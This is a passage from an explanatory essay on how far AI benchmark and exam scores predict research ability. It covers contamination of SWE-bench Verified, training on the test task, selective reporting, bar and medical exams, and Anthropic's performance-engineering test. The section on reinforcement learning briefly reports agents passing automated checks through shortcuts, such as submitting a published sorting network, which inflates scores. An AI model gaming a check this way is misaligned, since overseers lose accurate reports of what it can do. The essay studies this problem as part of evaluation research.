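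The reversal could be due to chance, because the scores at α = 99 are very close together and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scores do show that people would be overconfident about all eight models. At that setting, almost the whole score comes from questions the model gets wrong, and a score of 0.38 means that people would have given it a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right. For example, Llama 2 worked out an economic quantity correctly, which made people more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got a sum wrong.

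All eight models are more than two years old, and current ones make far fewer such errors. The study also didn't measure how well the same people could predict another person's answers. But its reasoning applies to any model with uneven abilities. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model can answer every question another model can, and more, and still do worse in use if people give it the wrong tasks. A laboratory takes the same risk when it assigns experiments to a model because the model won an olympiad medal.

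### Chains of research steps

Uneven abilities matter more in research than in an exam. A student who fails one question in six still gets the other marks, but a flawed experiment can make a good idea and a careful analysis worthless. Suppose a project has six steps, all of them must succeed, and success at one doesn't affect the others. The chance that the project succeeds is then the product of the six chances:

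| Chance of success at each step | Average | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 90% at all six | 90% | 53% |
| 87.5% at all six | 87.5% | 45% |
| 99% at five, 30% at one | 87.5% | 29% |

The last two rows have the same average, so the difference between 45% and 29% comes entirely from unevenness. Improving the five strong steps to 100% would raise the 29% only to 30%, while improving the weak step to 60% would double it to 57%. A benchmark average could rise for years through gains on the strong steps without making the project much more likely to succeed.

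The steps in a real project aren't independent, because a straightforward project tends to be easier at every stage. The chance of success is therefore higher than the product of the steps' probabilities, but never higher than the probability of the weakest step. In the last row, that limit is 30%.

A person can take over the step the model is weak at. If that person succeeds 90% of the time, the project's chance of success rises from 29% to 86%. Mollick's essay *The Shape of AI* gives a real example. An AI system did twelve work-years of reviewing scientific studies in two days, more accurately than human reviewers. The system couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data, so an expert still had to handle those cases. These cases caused less than 1% of the errors, but fully automating the review would require solving them.

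Retries can also help. If a reliable check exposes every failure, three attempts at the weak step raise its chance of success from 30% to 66%, and the whole project then succeeds 62% of the time. With five attempts, the figures are 83% and 79%. Programming and formal mathematics have such checks, which is one reason a weakness there may matter little.

Retries help less when the check is less reliable. Suppose a check passes every correct result but also one in five wrong ones. However often the model tries, only 68% of the results that pass will be correct, and the project will succeed 65% of the time. Retries also help only if the outcome can change. A success rate of 30% could mean that the model always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven, so retrying would not help.

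A model's poor choice of research questions is hard to correct, because choosing well depends on the taste and judgement that Mollick found lacking in Fable 5.2, and no automatic check can detect a dull question. An experienced researcher might notice at once, or only after months of work.

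## Training that targets the tests

Most benchmarks consist of sums, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers are easy to check automatically, unlike the choice of a research question. Developers can therefore train a model on similar tasks almost without limit, and its score can rise faster than the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Four things can raise a model's published test scores. Test questions can leak into the training data. A developer can train on material that resembles the test, or concentrate reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. A developer can also publish only its best results. Leaks and selective publication only make scores less trustworthy, but the two kinds of training give a model a real skill, which may or may not extend to research.

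### Contamination

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, when people copy a published benchmark's questions onto web pages that a developer later collects in bulk for training. A model that has stored an answer can repeat it without the reasoning the question was meant to test.

A developer can search its own training data for test questions. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. According to research reviewed in *BAITBENCH* (2026), a search for identical text alone misses paraphrased questions and can miss datasets derived from a benchmark.

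Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, but they can check for memorisation by writing new questions. GSM8K is a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, more than a thousand new problems of the same style and difficulty. Some models, including several from the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Memorised answers had therefore inflated some scores, but they didn't explain the leading models' high scores.

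A more recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each of its 500 tasks is a real problem from one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, and its fix has to pass tests it can't see. The projects' own fixes are also public, so they may have been in a model's training data.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

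OpenAI then had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out what they had memorized. Each model reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number.

This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores. Mistakes in the benchmark probably made the effect larger. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its older o3 model couldn't solve reliably and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned. A model that failed all 82 tasks could score at most 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. When scores are that close to the limit,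 remembering the original fix may help a model more than being better at programming.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and found much less contamination in it. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Leading models' scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes.

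### Training on the test task

*Training on the test task* means training on material similar to a test's, without using its actual questions. A developer might add multiple-choice questions to the pretraining text, or try several mixtures of text and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. The model gets better at the test's format and type of problem, but searching the training data for leaked questions won't detect the practice.

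Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect in 56 base models, which are models that have had only pretraining. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers estimated the computation used to train each one as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. They then fitted

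A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is training computation, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. They chose that date because developers' reports had begun to describe practices that might amount to training on the test task.

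The newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each test and tested the models again. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the gap shrank to about half a point on both tests. The remaining gap was not statistically significant.

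The researchers also created the gap deliberately by fine-tuning only some copies of the older models. Those copies led the others by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The lead disappeared when the researchers gave all the copies the same further fine-tuning.

Leaked questions could also have produced the original gap, so the researchers changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense). Both normally use a *cloze* format, in which the model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text, and the model never sees the options as a list. In this format, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag.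 Their lead on MMLU almost vanished when the researchers switched it to the cloze format.

A model that had memorised the questions should have had an advantage in both formats. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing more.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. A model that has practised on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems can solve more of them, so its higher score reflects real skill. Equal practice removes the gap because it teaches the older models the same skill. However, the experiment is evidence against treating a 19-point lead in arithmetic as a sign of a generally better model, since the newer models had no lead on ARC or HellaSwag in their usual format. All these models predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

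### Giving every model the same preparation

Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics, which took place at high altitude in Mexico City. The organisers didn't forbid such training, and other athletes took it up. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use this example to argue that testers should give every model the same training for a benchmark before running it, because it is very hard to find out what a model has already been trained on.

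In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in subjects from grammar to medicine. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 models, and compared the resulting rankings with those of the original models.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ across pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks on average put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order before the preparation and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately at first, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

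The first principal component's share of the variance also rose, from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among Qwen models alone. Much of the models' apparent specialisation therefore came from what they had been trained on. This favours the "deep" explanation of why scores rise together, but the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes a strong common factor likely.

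Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning creates the agreement by making all the models alike. They measured how well each original model predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. Among base models, these scores predicted the rankings after fine-tuning well, with an average τ of 0.78, so the order must reflect something the models already had. Among models tuned to follow instructions, the average τ was only 0.51.

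Giving models equal preparation before a test measures what they could do after adaptation, which suits a laboratory choosing a model to train further on its own research tasks. A laboratory that will use the model as released cares more about what it can do now, including anything it learned from targeted practice.

The method is also hard to apply widely, because many benchmarks have no training questions and some companies don't readily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models. None of the 24 benchmarks involved doing research, so the study can't show whether the adjusted rankings predict research performance better than the original ones.

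### Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade

*Reasoning Gym* (2025), a software library for reinforcement learning, has more than 100 generators that produce problems in areas such as algebra, logic and games, each with a program to check the answers. The supply of problems is practically unlimited, and developers can adjust the difficulty.

Training on problems whose solutions a program can check makes a model better at reaching checkable goals, even if it never sees a test question or a similar one. Benchmark designers also prefer these goals because they are easy to grade, so training and testing leave out the same skills. For example, models get little practice at deciding whether an experiment is worth running, and benchmarks rarely test this skill.

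Researchers can detect this imbalance by comparing a model's progress on automatically graded tasks with its progress on expert-graded tasks. If only the automatically graded scores improve, the benchmark average is a poor guide to research ability. One expert-graded benchmark is OpenAI's GDPval, which consists of professional tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. Such benchmarks are expensive, so there are far fewer of them.

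Models can also learn to pass the check through a shortcut, without doing the intended work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited records of 2,385 attempts on 15 agent benchmarks and found inflated scores on some automatically graded tasks. It defines inflation as a model's score with the shortcut minus its score on the same task without it.

In one task, an agent had to discover an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list in order. It submitted a solution that was already public and received full marks. The record contained no evidence that it had searched for a network itself. Using a published solution is sensible in real research, but here the score is weak evidence of whether the agent could find a new one.

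### Selective reporting

Selective reporting raises published scores without changing the model. A developer tests several versions, settings or benchmarks and publishes the best results. Suppose it tests five equally good versions, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be 2.3 points too high, which is as large as many gaps between leading models.

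Developers can also make a model look better by choosing which benchmarks to report. Suppose a model is worse than its rival overall but wins on a quarter of benchmarks. If the results are independent, a developer with five benchmarks will have at least one win to advertise 76% of the time. Real benchmark results are correlated, which lowers that figure, but Zhang and colleagues' results before fine-tuning show that benchmarks often rank models differently.

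The remedy is for an outside organisation to choose the benchmarks in advance and test every model with the same harness. Without that, readers should at least know which tests a developer ran. When Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8-Max in 2026, it ranked the model second only to Claude Fable 5 on internal benchmarks. According to a newsletter from WVU (2026), Alibaba didn't publish the details needed to check this ranking. Readers therefore can't rule out that Alibaba chose benchmarks that favoured its model, though the missing details aren't evidence that it did.

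Even with outside testing, a developer can measure version after version on the same benchmark and keep whichever scores best. The final model will then suit that benchmark unusually well. *BAITBENCH* counts this as a form of contamination, because information about the test reaches the model through the scores used to select it.

### How targeting weakens a forecast

The invented loadings used earlier gave a correlation of 0.48 between a test score and research success. Suppose developers now train for the test to different degrees, and the extra points are unrelated to both the original scores and research. If the original scores have variance V and targeting adds variance T, the new correlation is

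0.48 × √(V / (V + T))

The extra points increase the variance of the scores but not their covariance with research. If T equals V, the correlation falls to 0.48/√2 = 0.34. For a model 2 standard deviations above average on the test, the best guess for research drops from 0.96 standard deviations above average to 0.68. If T is three times V, the correlation falls to 0.24.

Targeting makes the ranking less informative only when its effect differs between developers. If every developer's training adds exactly 20 points, T is zero and the ranking is as informative as before. The scores would still be misleading in comparisons with older models or people.

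Coaching raises the same concern about admissions tests for people, but the measured gains are small. In a 2009 review, Derek Briggs, who studies educational measurement, put the average gain from coaching for the American SAT at about 10 to 20 points in mathematics and 5 to 10 in reading. Each section is scored from 200 to 800, with a standard deviation of a little over 100, so a 20-point gain is just under a fifth of a standard deviation. If half the candidates gain 20 points and the rest gain nothing, T is about 1% of V, and the correlation stays at 0.48 to two decimal places.

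People can't practise as much as models can. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained models on 600,000 mathematics problems, which was a small addition to the models' pretraining. At five minutes per problem, a student would need 50,000 hours to do them all, about half of their waking time up to the age of 20.

Targeted training does not make a test less predictive if research requires the skill that the model practised. Suppose again that T equals V, but that the points gained from targeting have a correlation of c with research success. The test score's correlation with research success is then (0.48 + c)/√2. This equals the original 0.48 when c is about 0.2, so a modest correlation is enough to keep the test as predictive as before, and a higher c makes it more predictive.

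Practice at fixing bugs might well meet that standard for machine learning research, which involves a lot of programming, while practice at picking one of four answers probably wouldn't. The connection is closest when the test consists of the work itself. In an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, gives the example of a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. Someone who wants those problems solved doesn't need to generalise from the score.

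### How far training spreads

If training on a narrow set of tasks also improves performance on very different ones, scores on the targeted tests exaggerate ability less. Small experiments have found some transfer of this kind. For example, models trained by reinforcement learning on the puzzle games Sokoban and Tetris also got better at other planning tasks. But when Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned small models, the models improved most on questions similar in difficulty to their training questions, even within a single subject.

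For leading models, the main evidence is still two Epoch AI results, one on a secret game and one on little-used programming languages. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) describes the game test, which has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, each with a single best move. Epoch AI doesn't publish the prompt, example positions or the models' answers, so a developer can't easily prepare for the test.

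Even so, improvement at these puzzles is limited evidence of transfer to very different work. The models' training data probably includes a great deal about the well-known game, and developers may have trained them on other games with similar puzzles.

The evidence from little-used programming languages comes from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can read the documentation and run the original, but some of the tests are hidden, so it can't pass by storing the expected outputs. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks this would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks.

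For its leaderboard, Epoch AI has models write 15 of the programs in two languages each, generally Go, which is popular, and Ada, which isn't. Models have seen much less code in the less common languages but score nearly the same in both, which suggests that skill at designing a large program mostly doesn't depend on the language.

Contamination is still possible, because most of the original programs are public and a model could translate code it remembered, but it probably wasn't the main reason for the models' success. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation, and models rebuilt several that showed none and failed to rebuild others that showed some.

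Neither test can show whether practice on easily checked tasks also improves a model's judgement about which experiment to run. Epoch AI treats it as an open question whether reinforcement learning has passed a threshold beyond which models improve at everything at once.

Burnham suggests keeping secret benchmarks in two unrelated areas, such as routine office work and video games, and checking whether models improve on both at the same time. The results wouldn't be conclusive, because a developer might happen to buy training tasks that closely resemble one of the secret tests.

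## Professional, admissions and hiring exams taken by language models

American bar examiners, who license lawyers, also keep their questions secret until exam day, but they don't rely on the exam alone. Most candidates have already spent seven years at university. Doctors also treat patients under supervision for years, and employers in both professions ask for references. The exam covers a sample of what candidates should have learned, and examiners assume that people who know the sample know most of the rest.

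Exams leave out some necessary knowledge because it is too obvious to ask about. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave VentureBeat an example from zoology. Anyone running a laboratory or a farmyard has to understand that every animal is born, lives for a while and dies, but a biology exam won't ask about it because every student knows it. Taking such basics for granted is reasonable with people but not with AI systems, as Prunty and colleagues pointed out about employers.

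Examiners can also check a human test by comparing scores with later outcomes. In *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?* (2025), Fauss, of the testing organisation ETS, notes that SAT scores correlate well with academic success. A model can get an excellent SAT score, but it won't go to university, so researchers need another outcome to compare with its score.

### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

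When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored in about the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. Martínez (2024) investigated where that figure came from in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*.

The Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use, has 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two longer written tasks based on supplied documents. The multiple-choice and written halves are worth 200 points each. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. Its total of 298 is above the most common pass mark, which is 270.

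OpenAI gave no source for the percentile. In a footnote, the researchers who ran the test mentioned a percentile chart from a recent exam, which Martínez identified as a likely source. The figure fits the Illinois chart for February 2019, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the February exam have already failed in July, and they score much lower. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were retaking the exam. ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* describes the same effect in more recent results.

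Examiners adjust the multiple-choice scores for difficulty so that, as The Bar Examiner explains, a score means the same from one sitting to the next. A percentile doesn't, because it also depends on who else took the exam. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile in several groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
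| July test-takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time test-takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time test-takers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

Simple arithmetic links the last two rows. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, and about 62% score below GPT-4. So out of every 100 first-timers, 69 pass, and 31 of those 69 do worse than GPT-4, which is 45%. (The paper's abstract says 48%.)

The original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* The recalculation relies on assumptions, such as that scores follow a bell curve. But a group made up mostly of people who had recently failed is clearly the wrong comparison for deciding whether GPT-4 matched qualified lawyers. Even with the right comparison group, a high percentile on the bar exam would mean less than one on an admissions test because, as Martínez points out, bar candidates have little reason to aim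 far above the pass mark.

GPT-4 did worst on the bar exam's essays, which resemble a lawyer's work more than the multiple-choice questions do. Its essay marks are also the least reliable. The graders were lawyers but reported no training in marking bar exams, and they compared GPT-4's answers with sample answers whose marks were unpublished. If the graders' marks were 9 points too high, GPT-4's essays would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time test takers.

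GPT-4's multiple-choice rank depended heavily on the prompt. When Martínez simply asked it to answer each question, it got 70.9% right, around the 48th percentile of those who passed. With the best prompt, which included sample questions and answers, it got 79.5% right and reached the 82nd percentile. A single percentile therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

GPT-4's improvement over its predecessor, GPT-3.5, also varied widely between exams. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 scored 80 percentile points higher on the bar exam, 40 higher on the LSAT (for admission to law school) and 36 higher on the verbal section of the GRE, a general test for graduate admissions. Both models scored at about the 54th percentile on the GRE's writing section.

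### Whether exams reward the wrong thing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argued in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* that OpenAI's exam results, whatever the percentile, gave very little evidence of how GPT-4 would handle professional work.

Narayanan and Kapoor based part of their argument on contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published after 12 September, around the time its training data ended. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had memorised programming problems. Contamination probably didn't affect its bar exam result, as Narayanan and Kapoor inferred from OpenAI's acknowledgements that its collaborators had run a new exam.

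Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection would apply even if every question were new to the model. Bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so practice on old questions can improve a model's score without making it much more useful. Practical skills are also hard to test in a standard form, so bar exams mostly test subject knowledge, which is where language models are strongest. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended studying professionals who use the models at work.

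In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed 1,000 open models' answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and concluded that the total score mainly reflects factual recall. This offers some support for the idea that exam scores overweight knowledge. Of the benchmark's 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, 78% are outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A laboratory that picked the top 50 models by total score would miss about 22% of the 50 that were best at the science and mathematics questions.

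That conclusion is stronger than the data justify. The audit treats the non-science questions as tests of recall, but they include formal logic, and the science questions include college biology, which requires a lot of memorising. More importantly, Paquin and Jain estimate that ability on the two sets correlates at 0.965 across models. The total is therefore a good guide to science ability, except when comparing models with similar totals.

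Paquin and Jain cite an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's answer labels are wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score only about 93.5%, and a higher score would require matching some of the wrong labels.

### Law exams since GPT-4

Models have become much better at the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. Descrybe's *AI built for law outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on legal reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro missed between 13 and 23 of 200 questions, so the weakest got 88.5% right. Extrapolating linearly from Martínez's conversions puts that score at roughly the 97th percentile of first-time test-takers. Descrybe sells a competing product, so it had no obvious reason to overstate the three models' scores.

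The format made a large difference on Indian legal exams. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with the highest-scoring human candidates. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them on all four multiple-choice exams, by an average of 14.3 points on the entrance exam for postgraduate law and 25.3 on an exam for senior judges in Delhi. But on three written papers, covering court practice, professional ethics and leading cases, all five graders gave the model a lower total than the human candidate. The model averaged 203 marks and the human 228.

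In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models reached the standard for Taiwan's written bar exam, which about the top third of candidates pass. But none passed the written exam for judges and prosecutors, which uses the same questions but weights the subjects differently. Other AI models marked the answers and may have given higher marks than people would.

Human experts were much harsher in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), where they gave essays by OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus an average of 25.6 out of 100. Giving the models the relevant statutes raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 30.4 to 37.1 but o3's only from 29.4 to 30.5, so a lack of legal knowledge probably wasn't o3's main problem. All three models are old, and their marks shouldn't be used to describe current ones.

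Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, describes a study in which 16 professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law and then graded answers without knowing whether a professor or an AI had written them. The AI answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Explaining contract law isn't the same as advising a client, and graders may reward fluent writing, but the result suggests that models can do more than answer multiple-choice questions.

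### Medical exams and medical work

Medicine has better evidence than law because researchers have tested models on tasks much closer to the job. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes accuracy as near-perfect on benchmarks such as MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) says that models also do well on the multiple-choice questions doctors answer to qualify in a specialty, but less well at complex medical reasoning.

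To test whether the scores reflect reasoning, Bedi and colleagues used the same method as Wang and colleagues. They took 100 MedQA questions, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and had a clinician check that this was now the right choice. They gave the 68 questions that passed to six models, in both the original and altered versions.

All six models scored lower. Llama 3.3 fell from 81% to 43%, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. The two models trained to reason at length lost much less. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 96% to 79%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 93% to 84%.

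Bedi and colleagues suggest that the models were partly matching familiar patterns. That is plausible for the four models whose accuracy fell most, and a hospital should be wary of any system whose accuracy halves when one option changes. But no doctors took the altered test, so it isn't clear how much of the drop is specific to models. As in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the models may also have learned to avoid options like the changed one. Bedi and colleagues' experiment shows that a MedQA score can exaggerate a model's robustness, but it doesn't measure how much the score exaggerates skill with patients.

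A model's high score can also be of little use if the user doesn't know what to tell it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever they normally would.

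The participants often left out important details and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. The trial therefore tested the person and the model together, and it doesn't show that the models lacked medical knowledge. But it is direct evidence against using an exam score to predict how well people and models do together. In an exam, the question writer has already decided which facts matter.

A 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* found a similar gap when no patient or member of the public was involved. Its 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, worked through 29 standard cases in stages, according to *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks*. Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. But the models were consistently poor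 at earlier steps, such as listing the conditions worth testing for.

Microsoft built MAI-DxO for those earlier steps. It starts with limited information about a patient and must choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. Several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and check one another's reasoning, and the system weighs the likely value of each test against its cost.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that there were 304 cases and that physicians without references got 22% right. On more ordinary emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. *Science* published the results in October 2026.

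This is evidence for transfer, because an AI system did better than physicians at much of the work a doctor does before the answer is obvious. Sceptics had argued that models could answer exam questions but couldn't do that work. The emergency cases matter most, because they are closer to daily practice and less likely than the journal's published cases to have been in the training data.

Park notes TechCrunch's criticism that the physicians in the comparison were generalists, whereas hospitals would give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. All the cases were simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that they didn't establish how patients would fare. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

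MAI-DxO's success also doesn't show that exam scores can predict which model will diagnose best. To test that, researchers would need to run many models with different exam scores in the same harness and see whether the higher-scoring models also made better diagnoses.

### Anthropic's test for performance engineers

Among hiring tests, Anthropic's test for performance engineers comes closest to selecting AI researchers. These engineers make programs run faster on accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Tristan Hume, a lead on the team, designed the test in late 2023, when the company had more promising applicants than it could interview. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), Hume describes how the test worked and why the company had to replace it.

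Anthropic gave applicants a slow program and a simulator of an imaginary accelerator chip. They had four hours to make the program finish in as few clock cycles as possible, mainly by getting the chip to do many things at once. The first version also contained a bug that they had to find. The problem had many possible improvements, so a score didn't depend on a single insight, and even strong applicants didn't run out of things to do. Applicants were allowed to use AI, as they would at work.

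More than 1,000 people have taken the test, and Anthropic has hired dozens of them. Hume considers it predictive. One applicant in the first group scored far above the rest and, soon after starting work, worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from their undergraduate degrees, with little else on their CVs.

These are examples rather than a correlation. Hume doesn't report how job performance varied with score, and Anthropic never saw how the people it rejected would have done on the job. But it's reasonable to believe a four-hour sample of the work distinguishes good engineers from mediocre ones, and this is more evidence than most hiring tests have.

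By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume used Opus 4 to find where the problem became difficult, made that the new starting point, and cut the time limit to two hours.

The second version of the test lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory couldn't deliver data any faster. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick that gets around the limit. By the end of the two hours it had matched the best human score, which was set by an applicant who had made heavy use of Claude 4.

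The hint matters for a forecast because in research, usually nobody can tell a model that a better result exists. Opus 4.5 had the skill to find the trick but gave up too early, and its final score in that session doesn't distinguish giving up early from lacking the skill.

Hume also reports how fast a program each model could produce on the second version's simulated chip. Fewer cycles are better:

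| Model and conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2 hours in a special harness | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many more than 2 hours in that harness | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in that harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

The casual session roughly equalled the best human result in two hours. With more time and a better harness, the same model needed 24% fewer cycles than in that session. When Sonnet 4.5 had much longer to work, it also beat Opus 4.5's two-hour result, so which model does better can depend on how much time each gets. The best human solution without a time limit was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced.

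Anthropic didn't conclude that Opus 4.5 could replace the engineers whose scores it had matched. Hume says the engineers still had plenty to do, including difficult debugging, designing systems, working out how to check that those systems were correct, and simplifying code that Claude had written. The test had always left out most of this work because it is hard to assess objectively in a few hours. This mattered little when all the test-takers were people, since someone who could optimise the program could probably learn to do the rest. Anthropic couldn't assume the same of Claude. Several models released since then may do more of this work.

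Some colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume preferred to look for a problem that people could still solve better than AI, and began with one of the hardest optimisations from the job, rearranging data inside a chip. Claude Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think. Engineers on many platforms have struggled with that problem, so the model's training data probably included a lot of material on it.

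For the version that worked, Hume wrote a much stranger test, a set of puzzles for a machine with a tiny set of instructions. The puzzles were inspired by the programming games of the studio Zachtronics and asked for the shortest possible solutions. The starter code offered no debugging tools, so applicants also had to decide whether to build their own. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it, which was medium-hard, and colleagues confirmed that people could still outperform the model. Early scores correlated well with the quality of applicants' past work.

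Hume regrets giving up the realism of the original. The new puzzles may be good predictors for people because nobody has practised them, so a high score indicates an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But they could understate Claude's ability. An engineering manager who saw only that Opus 4.5 had failed the puzzles would underestimate how well it could optimise a program for an ordinary accelerator, which it had already done as well as the best applicant.

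## Measuring how efficiently a system learns instead of what it can already do

Hume's puzzles seem to work on human applicants because nobody has practised them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that tests of AI should work the same way. He considered skill at a task poor evidence of intelligence because developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or adding practice data. He proposed measuring *skill-acquisition efficiency* instead: how little experience a system needs to learn a new skill, given what it already knows.

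### Chollet's formula

Slightly simplified, the formula is

I = average over tasks T of [ω_T × Σ_C p_C × GD_C / (P_T + E_C)]

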